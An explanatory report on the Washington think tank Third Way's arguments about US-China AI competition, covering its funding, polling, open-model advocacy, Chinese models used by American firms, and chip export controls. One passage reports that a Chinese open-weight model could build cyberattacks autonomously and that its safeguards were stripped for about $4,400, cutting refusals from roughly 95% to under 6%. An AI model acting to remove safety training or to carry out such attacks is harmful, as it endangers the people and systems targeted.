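# Third Way on US-China Competition in AI and Advanced Technology

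## Third Way and how it defines the rivalry with China

Third Way is a center-left think tank in Washington that writes policy advice and political messaging mainly for Democrats. Since 2022 its staff have argued in memos, reports and opinion polls that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence and other digital technology, because the leading country's rules and values will spread along with its products. Some of them call China an adversary and others call it a competitor, which affects how far harm to China counts as a gain for the United States.

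### The organization and its money

Third Way was founded in 2005, according to *Think Tank Funded by Elites and Corporations Tells Democrats to Drop Small*, a critical article by Shaw (2025) for the investigative outlet Sludge. Third Way writes for elected officials, advocates, journalists and other people with political influence. It judges its success by whether its ideas have changed a national policy or debate, so its papers are openly advocacy. Its honorary co-chairs in 2022 included Democratic Senators Joe Manchin, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons (The Washington Times, 2022).

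Two linked nonprofits use the Third Way name. Third Way is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without limit. Third Way Institute is a 501(c)(3), a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax. The charity mostly funds the advocacy group. In 2023 it spent $20.4 million, including a $19.8 million grant to Third Way, according to *Third Way Institute*, a profile on the conservative Capital Research Center's website InfluenceWatch.

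Third Way does not name its donors, and the law does not require it to. Shaw searched tax filings and corporate disclosures and found that the donors included wealthy investors and groups backed by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on filings that show gifts to Third Way from CVS Health and Johnson & Johnson.

Third Way has also received money from technology companies. Google includes it in a 2025 list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US public policy team. The list gives no amounts and names several hundred groups, from the American Civil Liberties Union to the Federalist Society. It also includes the "Third Way Foundation", a different organization, which SourceWatch's *Third Way Foundation* identifies as the body behind the Progressive Policy Institute, another Democratic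 think tank. MapLight's *Facebook, Google and Amazon Pour Money Into Policy Shops as Breakup Debates* reports that both Google and Facebook gave to Third Way itself, apparently in 2018. Third Way therefore has a financial tie to at least one company that builds leading AI models and would profit from policies that favor American models. Nobody has disclosed how much money is involved or whether any of it paid for work on China.

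### The documents, 2022 to 2026

Third Way's work on China began with *Introducing Third Way's US-China Digital World Order Initiative*, a memo of June 8, 2022, by Valerie Shen, who then led its National Security Program, and Jayson Browder, a visiting fellow. They announced a campaign to have the United States and its allies, instead of China, set the rules for the world's digital technology. They called the American way of governing data, speech and technology "digital democracy" and the Chinese way "digital autocracy". They planned a network of experts on surveillance, disinformation and advanced technology, a nonpartisan advisory board, and proposals that members of Congress could turn into law.

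Third Way held the launch event two weeks later at the International Spy Museum in Washington. The Washington Times reported that officials from the Defense Department, the State Department and the National Security Council spoke, and that Mac Thornberry, a former Republican congressman from Texas, took part. Shen told the audience that the United States would need its own plan to win, backed by government, technology companies and both parties.

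AI had only a small part in the 2022 memo, which Shen and Browder wrote almost six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their examples were mostly telecommunications equipment, hacking, censorship and the digital yuan, and AI came up as part of facial-recognition cameras and the Chinese military's plans. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a July 17, 2024 report by Shen and Jim Kessler, Third Way's executive vice president for policy, made AI central. Shen alone wrote the next report, *Clash of the Tech Titans*, published on October 23, 2024. Third Way files the memo and both reports under National Security.

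Third Way's later papers had different authors. Mike Sexton, its senior policy advisor for AI and digital technology, wrote its 2025 AI papers, including an agenda for Democratic leaders and a paper on open models. Jones (2025) covered the agenda in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump’s AI agenda*, which the news site Semafor published on the day President Trump published his own AI plan. It is a little unclear which Third Way program Sexton belongs to. West Virginia University's short biography, *Mike Sexton*, places him in the Economics Program, but in July 2025 Third Way listed his press appearances under National Security.

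On May 13, 2026, just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Third Way published *Will Trump Give Away the Farm in Beijing?* by Sumona Guha and Mary Sagatelova. The memo carries no program's name, and Sagatelova's other writing for Third Way includes its clean-energy newsletter. Third Way published another memo, *Tech Realism*, in November 2026. Shen's program supplied the framework for the series, but people who work on AI policy, energy and political messaging have since used it, so the series is not the doctrine of one national security team.

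### Chips, controls, open models and distillation

Four technical terms recur in these papers. An advanced AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H200, powerful enough to train or run leading AI models at scale. Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs are good. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Few companies can make such chips, so they are an obvious target for a government that wants to slow a rival's AI industry. The government can restrict access to them with an export control, a rule that bans the sale of a good or technology abroad or requires a license for it.

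The finished model is much harder to restrict. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Third Way calls this "open-source AI", although developers often publish the parameters without the training data or code. Once the parameters are public, the developer cannot recall them. Even a company that keeps its parameters secret may lose some of its advantage to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one to copy its abilities. Distillation requires a large number of the existing model's answers but far less computing power than the original developer used, and chip controls do not directly prevent it.

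As of late 2026, American companies offer the strongest publicly available models. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which trail the American leaders by some months. In September 2026, Trump turned down calls from within the industry to slow AI development, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Third Way criticizes Trump's China policy but shares the premise that leadership in AI is worth winning. Its authors have tried to be more careful in describing what sort of opponent China is.

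### Adversary, partner, competitor

In 2022, Shen and Browder distinguished China from the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union shared so few economic and political interests with the United States, they argued, that damaging it almost always served American interests. The Chinese and American economies depend on each other, and the two governments share some aims, such as limiting climate change. Shen and Browder therefore described China as an adversary but also "sometimes a partner", and the contest as not zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Ruth Berry, a State Department official, took a similar position at the launch event, saying that the Biden administration did not want to decouple the two economies but would work with allies to protect areas critical to national and economic security.

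Yet Shen and Browder also called the competition between digital democracy and digital autocracy a "must-win fight". The two descriptions are compatible only if they apply to different things. Trade and climate policy can leave both countries better off. In Shen and Browder's view, rules for data and speech cannot, because either liberal or authoritarian norms will become the world's default. They never draw this distinction themselves, and it would be hard to maintain. Selling an advanced AI chip, for example, is profitable trade but also adds to the buyer's digital power, so calling the relationship as a whole "not zero-sum" doesn't settle whether to sell one.

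Third Way did not settle on a term afterwards. A February 2025 post left open whether the two countries were enemies, adversaries or competitors. In May 2026 Guha and Sagatelova wrote that "Americans see China as a serious competitor, not an enemy", but this is a claim about voters, and they offer no definition of their own. Their memo describes Xi as coming to the summit to extract all he can from a weakened president, which would fit an adversary equally well. Calling China a competitor also helps them politically, because it lets them attack Trump both for empty toughness and for giving too much away.

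Shen and Browder's contrast between China as a competitor and the Soviet Union as an enemy suggests that a measure against China has to leave the United States better off, whereas hurting an enemy is worth something in itself. Third Way's polling is consistent with this, since its respondents cared more about benefits at home than about beating China.

### The poll behind the claim

Guha and Sagatelova call Third Way's opinion research "unambiguous" and link to Sagatelova and Becker's memo of August 5, 2025, *Shifting into High Gear*. The polling firm Impact Research conducted the memo's survey with Third Way from May 1 to 8, 2025, by telephone and by text messages linking to a web questionnaire. The survey sampled 800 registered voters nationwide and an extra 200 East Asian American voters, and the margin of error was ±3.5 percentage points.

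In that survey, 42% of respondents called China a competitor and 29% called it an enemy. Third Way and Impact Research had run a similar poll from July 13 to 19, 2023, so some of the results can be compared.

| Answer | July 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China is an enemy | 36% | 29% |
| The US should cooperate and find areas of agreement with China | 32% | 52% |
| The US should defend its interests and stand up to China | 60% | 43% |
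| China is the greatest risk to US national security | 64% | 42% |
| China is the greatest risk to the US economy | 82% | 66% |

The share who saw China as an ally or trade partner rose by eight points over the same period. Sagatelova and Becker think this was because voters had come to see how much of what they own comes from China and feared that aggressive measures would raise prices, not because they felt affection for China. Voters were still wary of Chinese companies when asked about a foreign company offering to buy a struggling local factory and help keep it open. With a German buyer, 67% were in favor and 21% against, compared with 32% in favor and 55% against with a Chinese buyer.

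The trend is unlikely to be due to chance alone. For two random samples of 800, the margin of error on the change in the "enemy" share is about 4.6 points. The seven-point fall in that share exceeds this margin, and the 20-point swing toward cooperation far exceeds it. However, the pollsters interviewed likely 2024 voters in 2023 and registered voters, a broader group, in 2025, which could explain part of the seven-point fall.

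The wording of the questions raises more doubt. In the cooperation question, which Sagatelova and Becker print, respondents chose between "Cooperating and Finding Areas of Agreement with China" and "Defending America's Interests and Standing Up to China". Each option combines two ideas, so neither fits someone who wants to defend American interests by finding areas of agreement, which is roughly Third Way's own position. The trend may still be valid if the options stayed the same, but the 52% is a poor measure of how many people want cooperation. For the question about competitors and enemies, they give percentages without the wording, so readers can't tell how the interviewers described each choice. Wording can matter a good deal. Five national polls in 2026 found that between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI is moving too fast or should slow down, and Hendrix notes that each pollster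 phrased the question differently.

Third Way commissioned the 2023 survey to "help Democrats respond to Republican attacks" over clean energy and China, according to its *How to Talk About Clean Energy and China in 2024*. Voters at that time trusted Republicans more to handle competition with China, according to Third Way's *America's Will to Win*, and the 2025 memo presents an even split between the parties as an opening for Democrats. An organization with that purpose chooses the questions and decides which answers to publish. Its numbers can still be sound, and Sagatelova and Becker reported some findings that a campaigner might have left out, including that clean energy was a low priority for most voters and that messages about Chinese "dominance" moved them less than messages about what Americans stood to gain. A poll like this is good evidence of which arguments work on voters and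 fair evidence of a trend, but weaker evidence of how the public would weigh a policy that the interviewers never raised.

AI policy falls into that last group. The survey covered trade, tariffs and clean energy, and Sagatelova and Becker report no results on AI models, advanced chips or export controls. The closest results are that 83% thought it extremely or very important to guard against Chinese cyberattacks, and that 24% chose clear rules against intellectual property theft as the top priority when American and Chinese companies work together. The interviews were also a year old when Guha and Sagatelova relied on them, and opinion was changing quickly during that period.

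The slogan became stronger as it was repeated. In the survey, a plurality of 42% called China a competitor, and nearly three in ten voters still said "enemy". Three days after the memo came out, Sagatelova (2025), in the clean-energy newsletter *On the Grid*, presented this as what Americans in general think, and in 2026 the competitor became a "serious" one. *Majority of Americans now want to cooperate with China, poll finds* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, led with a different figure from the same survey, the 52% who want to cooperate, which Guha and Sagatelova leave out. Guha and Sagatelova do add that Americans believe the United States can win the competition by playing to its strengths, but Sagatelova and Becker give no percentage for that belief.

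## Why Third Way wants America to lead: values, companies and open models

Third Way gave its reasons for wanting American leadership in several papers between 2022 and 2025. None of them sets out the whole argument, but together they amount to this:

1. Digital technology carries the values of the state that shapes it.
2. The country whose companies win the markets outside China and the United States sets the standards there.
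3. American companies are the means of winning those markets.
4. So American leadership in technology is a security interest as well as a commercial one.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If a product doesn't reflect its home country's politics, for instance, Chinese success abroad mainly hurts the American companies that lose sales.

### Digital democracy and digital autocracy

Shen and Browder explained digital democracy and digital autocracy mainly by contrasting them. In a digital democracy, free speech, privacy, truth, human rights and accountability guide how a country governs the internet and uses powerful technologies. In a digital autocracy, the state has unlimited access to sensitive data, watches its citizens through cameras and social media, punishes dissent and controls what people can read. They believed that China meant to export this system, much as the Soviet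 Union had tried to spread communism. They pointed to China Standards 2035, a state project to rewrite the world's technical standards.

However, Third Way uses "standards" to mean both technical standards and political norms. Technical standards determine how devices work together, such as how a phone connects to a mast, while political norms govern what a government may do with the data from that phone. A country can adopt a technical standard written in China and still have strict privacy laws, and a government can censor the internet using American routers. The argument is stronger when a product has a political function built in, or when its maker must obey Beijing.

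Shen (2024), in *Clash of the Tech Titans*, gives examples of both. Alibaba's cloud-computing website showed customers how to pick out Uyghur faces in images and videos. The research group Citizen Lab found that WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, monitored files sent between accounts registered outside China and used them to improve its censorship of accounts registered inside it. Chinese law also requires companies to give the state their data. Some of her other evidence is weaker. She criticizes Baidu for saying it will disclose personal information when a government authority requires it, but American companies also hand over data under lawful orders. Courts and laws limit those orders to different degrees in the two countries, which is a difference between the governments more than between the companies' products.

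It is also unclear how much the technology changes the countries that buy it. Shen and Kessler (2024), in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, concede that China's offer may appeal to leaders who already lean authoritarian. If such leaders buy surveillance systems because they want surveillance, an American company could win the contract only by selling something similar, and American market share would do little for democracy.

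### Six contrasts of values

Shen and Kessler compare six pairs of American and Chinese values and assess how each affects the AI competition. Their conclusions are more mixed than the 2022 memo would suggest.

| American value / Chinese value | Side favored, according to Shen and Kessler | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free market / market authoritarianism | United States | Beijing accepts slower growth to keep control of companies |
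| Rule of law / rule of state | China in speed, United States over time | China regulates faster, but its sudden crackdowns scare investors |
| Privacy and equal treatment / collectivism and deference to authority | China in amount of data, United States in quality | The Chinese state collects more, while the American population is more diverse |
| Free speech and free press / social harmony | Neither clearly | Disinformation destabilizes the US, while censorship fed the 2022 protests in China |
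| Pluralism / homogeneity | United States | It attracts researchers from abroad |
| "Beacon of democracy" / "Middle Kingdom" | Still contested | The US has allies and legitimacy, but China spreads its technology faster |

So the United States has a clear advantage in only two of the six. Shen and Kessler acknowledge that strong privacy rights limit how much data American developers can gather, but say the country should keep those rights anyway. That is reasonable, but it means some democratic values are worth having despite their effect on the race, so those values can't also be the reason America will win it.

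The discussion of data has aged badly. Shen and Kessler thought that mass surveillance, and a public that mostly accepts it, gave China more data and a more detailed picture of each person. In a 2022 survey they cite, only 19% of Chinese consumers were unwilling to give personal information in return for personalized services. Shen and Kessler expected American diversity to make up for this by improving data quality, but they offer no evidence that a diverse population produces better models. Camera footage is useful for training facial recognition, but language models learn mostly from text, and developers in either country can collect much of that from the public internet. American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026, so China's supposed advantage in data was not decisive.

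Shen and Kessler reported that the United States had 57% of the world's AI researchers and China had 12%. They also wrote that 29% of top-tier researchers came from China, more than from any other country, but that over half of these went on to live and work in the United States. If both sets of figures describe the same group, researchers from China made up at least a quarter of the American total. This supports Shen and Kessler's view that the United States can't win without working visa policies, and it also means the American lead could shrink quickly if Chinese researchers stayed at home. The figures date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show the balance in late 2026.

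### Companies as proxies

If technology spreads values, someone has to sell it. Shen calls technology companies "the proxies" in the fight over who sets the world's rules. Because each country keeps out many of the other's companies, she expects them to compete mainly in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. She profiles ten Chinese companies and names rivals for each:

- Baidu: Google
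- Alibaba: Amazon
- Tencent: Meta and Amazon
- Xiaomi: Apple
- ByteDance, which owns TikTok: Meta and YouTube
- Huawei: Cisco, Apple and Nvidia
- Ant Group: PayPal
- BYD: Tesla, General Motors and Ford
- SenseTime: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon
- SMIC, a chip manufacturer: TSMC, which is Taiwanese, as Shen points out

Huawei fits her argument best. When she wrote, it operated in over 170 countries and had more than 30% of the world market for telecommunications equipment. It claimed to have built over 160 "smart cities" in 100 countries, with security cameras and facial recognition. American intelligence agencies saw it as a possible route for Chinese spying, and ten European Union members, Japan and Australia had banned its products. American sanctions from 2019 seemed to push it into a crisis, but smartphone sales helped its revenue recover, and in February 2024 Nvidia named it a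 major competitor in AI chips.

The Huawei case gives less support to the premise that American companies are the means of winning. Shen names Cisco as Huawei's main American rival in network equipment, but Cisco mostly makes routers and other internet hardware. Huawei's main Western competitors in radio equipment for mobile networks are Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. A country looking for an alternative to Huawei's 5G masts would probably have bought from one of them, so making American companies larger would not have helped much. The fear of spying is also separate from the argument about values, because it depends on Beijing's power over the supplier and would be just as serious if no buyer ever adopted a Chinese norm.

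### "Bigger may be better"

Kessler (2025) published *Maybe Big Ain't So Bad* on February 10, 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken American technology stocks with a cheap and capable model. He argues that each country's technology sector will decide its economic and military strength, and that companies are competing as well as countries. Since China has giant companies, he thinks the United States needs its own to compete with them, and he concludes that "bigger may be better on the US side".

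He matches companies less closely than Shen does, pairing Nvidia, which designs chips, with SMIC, which manufactures them. More importantly, his examples show that large American companies compete with large Chinese ones, but they don't establish that the companies succeed because of their size.

The post never mentions antitrust law, although in August 2024 a federal judge had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Supporters of antitrust enforcement would object that companies innovate because they fear their rivals, and that a dominant company can get by with less effort. Kessler's examples support this objection. TikTok was a newcomer that reached a billion users faster than Facebook, YouTube or Instagram had. DeepSeek was not one of the American giants it alarmed. OpenAI was also a small company when it released ChatGPT.

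Kessler offers no reply, but a reasonable one is that training a leading model costs more than most companies can afford. Even OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power. This is a good argument for having some very large companies, but it does little to justify letting them buy up or shut out smaller ones, which antitrust law restricts. Kessler also names Google among the companies that keep America ahead, but doesn't mention that Google gives money to Third Way.

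### The case for open models

Third Way had taken monopoly more seriously in a paper published eleven days before Kessler's post. *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative* (2025) argues that free models such as Meta's Llama make it less likely that one chatbot will corner the market. But Third Way is more concerned about China. Developers around the world would rather build on a good free model than create their own, so Third Way wants the best free models to be American. The paper supports this with comparisons to encryption and Android.

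Third Way expects open models to benefit from outside scrutiny, as encryption has, and thinks the government could adapt to them as it has to encryption. In 1977 the US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method of scrambling data, for anyone to use. Cryptographers trust such a method only after experts have studied it and failed to break it, so it has to be public. Strong encryption also helps criminals and spies, but the government has adapted, for example by buying tools to break into phones.

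As the comparison shows, a technology can be worth publishing even though criminals will use it, but publishing a model gives away something different from publishing a cipher. A good cipher depends on a secret key, so an attacker who knows the method still can't read the messages. Anyone who downloads a model that can find and exploit flaws in software gains that ability. Old models are also more dangerous to other people than old ciphers. Once computers became fast enough to break DES, anyone who kept using it mainly put their own data at risk. A developer can't recall a released model, and someone who keeps an old copy can use it to attack others.

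In January 2025, Third Way could write that the known cases of Llama abuse could be counted on one hand. The risk is harder to dismiss now. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported on a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. According to an American developer, it could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as an American model that had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post on the chairmen's report, gives an estimated cost of $4,400 for removing the Zhipu model's safeguards, which lowered its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Third Way could answer, perhaps correctly, that such abilities will become public whether or not American companies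 publish theirs, but a rival American model would not take the Chinese one out of circulation.

Third Way hoped Llama would gain market share the way Android did. Google offered Android to every phone maker, so companies such as Samsung could build good phones more cheaply than Apple. That attracted app developers, and Android now has 3.9 billion users.

The mechanism seems to work, but Chinese companies have gained the most from it, as Third Way was right to worry they would in early 2025. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how low prices and open weights attract users, whose improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. According to Bot Mutiny, the House chairmen found that Chinese models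 made up 41% of downloads on the leading site over the previous year, and that the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

But Google has control over Android that the maker of an open model lacks. It keeps updating the system and runs the app store that most users outside China rely on, whereas a downloaded model can run without any contact with its developer. Third Way mentions that Huawei built its closed phone system, HarmonyOS, on top of Android. Kessler links to a report that Chinese researchers built a military model from Llama. In both cases Chinese organizations used open American technology for their own purposes without becoming any more liberal.

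Third Way concedes that AI may not follow Android's path, that people can run open models without supervision, and that abuse of an open model is harder to stop. It also concedes that the billions of parameters in a language model are "nearly inscrutable", unlike the code of a phone's operating system, which experts can explain. That weakens the comparison with encryption, which depends on experts being able to understand what they inspect. Inscrutable parameters also mean that a model could have political leanings its users don't notice.

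### American companies on Chinese models

Shen had expected the contest to take place mostly outside the United States, but by 2026 Chinese open-weight models were also spreading among American companies. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported for the cybersecurity news site The Record that the House chairmen found startups and Fortune 500 companies were choosing these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize.

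IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies the chairmen examined. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its use of that base model became public only after an independent developer worked it out.

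The chairmen compare all this with Huawei. American carriers bought its equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The chairmen also share Third Way's premise about values, writing that a company that adopts a model brings in its developers' influence, including their priorities and assumptions. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, likewise warned that widespread use of Chinese AI would embed Communist Party ideology in foreign systems.

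There is good evidence that Chinese models restrict their answers about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other models less than 3%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which suggests censorship more than a lack of ability. Pan and Xu caution, however, that their study can't prove that regulation was the cause.

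It is less certain that these limits remain when someone downloads the model's weights. A company can train the restrictions into the model, or it can filter answers on its own servers, in which case a downloaded copy would not have the filter. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese models, including open-weight ones, refused more often when the request concerned China. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which DeepSeek's R1 model passed its censorship on to models distilled from it. However, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on China differed from those of a mostly Western group of models, but that the difference disappeared in the version hosted by Amazon. Most likely, some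 restrictions are in the weights, and hosting and later changes affect how often they show.

For a company like Airbnb, it also matters which subjects prompt political messaging from Chinese models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, describes a test of four Chinese models on 40 topics in 36 countries, with Taiwan scored separately. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi switched to Beijing's messaging in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, even when the question had nothing to do with China. Qwen did this much less often. The models answered questions about food, geography and most economic subjects normally.

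Taiwan was the exception, with Qwen giving politically slanted answers to 97.5% of questions about it. Its answer to a question about the island's national cuisine began with the claim that Taiwan belongs to China. A travel company's customer service could plausibly get that question. CEIAS used another AI model to score the answers, ran each question once and reached the models through a service that may alter their behavior. Airbnb has also customized its version of Qwen, which may behave differently.

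American models aren't necessarily neutral either. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*, found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favorably when asked in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus. A government that fills the internet with its own media can influence models it doesn't control, so American leadership in AI would not by itself keep Beijing's views out of them.

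The adoption of Chinese models is therefore better evidence for Third Way's prediction about the market than for its premise about values. A Chinese model can summarize support calls without spreading Beijing's politics, though it would be a bad choice for teaching history or answering questions about human rights.

Dependence is a separate worry, and the comparison with Huawei only partly holds here too. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer, and running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Beijing could withhold the next version of a model, though it can't switch off one a company has already downloaded. The chairmen cite reports that it has considered restricting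 foreign access to its most advanced models. How much that would hurt American companies depends on whether they could get an equally cheap and capable model elsewhere, and the chairmen say no American developer offers one yet.

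## Chip export controls, alliances and defense

Developers abroad are more likely to choose American models if Chinese companies struggle to build good rivals. The United States tries to slow those companies mainly by restricting exports of advanced AI chips. Third Way said little about chip controls in its 2025 AI papers, but in May 2026 Guha and Sagatelova called for stronger ones. By then the rules had already changed direction several times.

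### The chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls in October 2022, covering the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for its Chinese customers, and BIS restricted those too in October 2023. Nvidia then made the H20, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that opposed its sale, describes as a cut-down chip created specifically for China. The H20 was much weaker at training, but its fast memory made it good at inference, which means running a finished model to answer users.

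The Trump administration extended the controls to Nvidia's H20 chip in the spring of 2025, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025). In July it reversed course and let Nvidia and AMD resume sales. Castro (2025) welcomed that decision in *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move*. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

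A larger step came on January 13, 2026, when BIS issued a rule that opened the way for exports of the H200, a chip less advanced than Nvidia's best but well ahead of what China can make, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would deny licenses for such chips. It now decides case by case, provided that the chip stays below limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth.

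The rule also requires an exporter to certify that its sales of a chip to China stay below half of its sales of the same chip for use in the United States. If Nvidia has sold 100,000 of a chip for American use, it may sell almost 50,000 to China, and the limit rises as American sales grow. The count includes all sales since the chip's release, and IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* estimates that the rule allowed up to 900,000 H200-equivalents from the start. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, which is over twice that limit.

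Several of the other conditions look hard to enforce. Exporters must certify that Chinese orders don't delay American ones, but IAPS points out that BIS has no reliable way to check. Chinese buyers must promise to keep the chips away from the military, but nobody can switch off an H200 from abroad. A US laboratory must also test each shipment, so the chips enter the country on their way to China. This lets the government charge a 25% import tariff that works as an export fee, which IAPS estimates would raise at most about $6.75 billion.

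By May, though, Nvidia had apparently sold no H200s to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that no sale was final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* explains that Beijing can approve imports selectively or require companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of approval. During those months, Beijing was probably doing more than Washington to keep H200s out of China.

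A new BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tightened US export controls again by covering third-party data centers abroad, which Chinese companies had been renting. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exporters would need licenses to ship to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. The rule also treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Cloud companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, who no longer runs Nvidia.

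The November rule covered other countries and chip rentals, and it seems to have left the January policy in place. In December 2026, a Chinese company could therefore apply to buy an H200 but not Nvidia's newer chips, and it needed permission to rent large numbers of restricted chips abroad.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but the meetings did little to change the chip rules. Washington made the year's two main changes on its own, one in January and the other three days before the third meeting, held in Shenzhen on November 19. That meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). China's account of the talks mentions a pledge of more cooperation on AI, but its Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures over the latest curbs. China Money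 Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) gives January 10 as the deadline for extending the two countries' trade truce. The chip rules could still become part of a deal on the truce.

### How much the controls have slowed China

In June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American chip production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. The institute estimated Huawei's production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, so American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's.

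Chips also cost more to make in China. SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and the share of its chips that work is reportedly about a third of TSMC's, according to the Asia Society. The controls on chipmaking machines probably contribute more to these problems than the ban on selling chips does.

Most of these estimates come from people who favor controls. Statements by Chinese companies are more convincing, since the companies have little to gain from telling investors they are short of chips. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all publicly said that access to advanced chips is their major constraint.

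However, China has more chips than it makes. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis found more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. An older Nvidia chip such as the H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would be about a million of them. This rough conversion suggests that China got about as many chips despite the controls as the January rule would have let it buy. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, at least until November.

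The controls have affected Chinese models much less than the production figures suggest, and the best ones are only some months behind. Smuggled and rented chips, distillation and more efficient training methods explain part of this. A shortage of chips may also limit how many people a Chinese company can serve more than it limits how good its best model is. The size of the delay is uncertain because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without controls, but it is hard to read these figures as showing no delay.

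Large legal sales would reduce it. IAPS calculates that 900,000 H200-equivalents would equal about two years of Chinese chip production. The underlying estimates of Chinese output range from 227,400 to 606,400 similar chips a year, so the true figure could be between one and a half and four years. This measures computing power, and Chinese models would not necessarily advance by the same amount of time.

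### What Third Way said about controls

Third Way's *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release*, a short blog post of predictions and warnings, came out on February 10, 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 model shook the stock market. Third Way expected accelerationism, the view that faster AI development is a moral good, to become Republican orthodoxy, and it feared that support for guardrails would fade. It repeated its case for open models and warned that some of AI's risks might grow unnoticed while Washington and Silicon Valley hurried ahead.

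Third Way argues that Western inventions have long reached China and that sanctions "can slow but not stop" this, especially if China steals intellectual property or copies models through distillation. It also calls constraining mere access to frontier AI (the most capable models) "unrealistic" once reasoning models are open. It concludes that energy and inference will decide who keeps the lead.

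Sexton's *An AI Agenda for a New Era* (July 2025) calls for "an aggressive export strategy to counter China" but doesn't mention chip controls. It appeared about a week after Trump allowed H20 sales to resume, though Sexton had probably written most of it by then. He presents the export strategy as part of working with allies and trading partners, so he most likely meant selling American AI to other countries, not selling more chips to China. Whittaker's *The Future of Tech* (later in 2025) calls winning the AI race a "national imperative" and doesn't mention chip controls either.

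Guha and Sagatelova took a firmer line in May 2026. They wanted the administration to strengthen export controls and stop trading access to advanced chips, AI capabilities and dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) for short-term deals with China. They cited the H200 decision as an example of the confusion in Trump's policy, but didn't say which chips the controls should cover or whether BIS should withdraw the January rule.

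### Whether the positions fit together

Third Way can consistently ask for stronger chip controls even if sanctions can't stop China and nobody can constrain access to frontier AI. In its February post, Third Way says that access to models is hard to restrict. The May memo is largely about chips, which are much easier to control.

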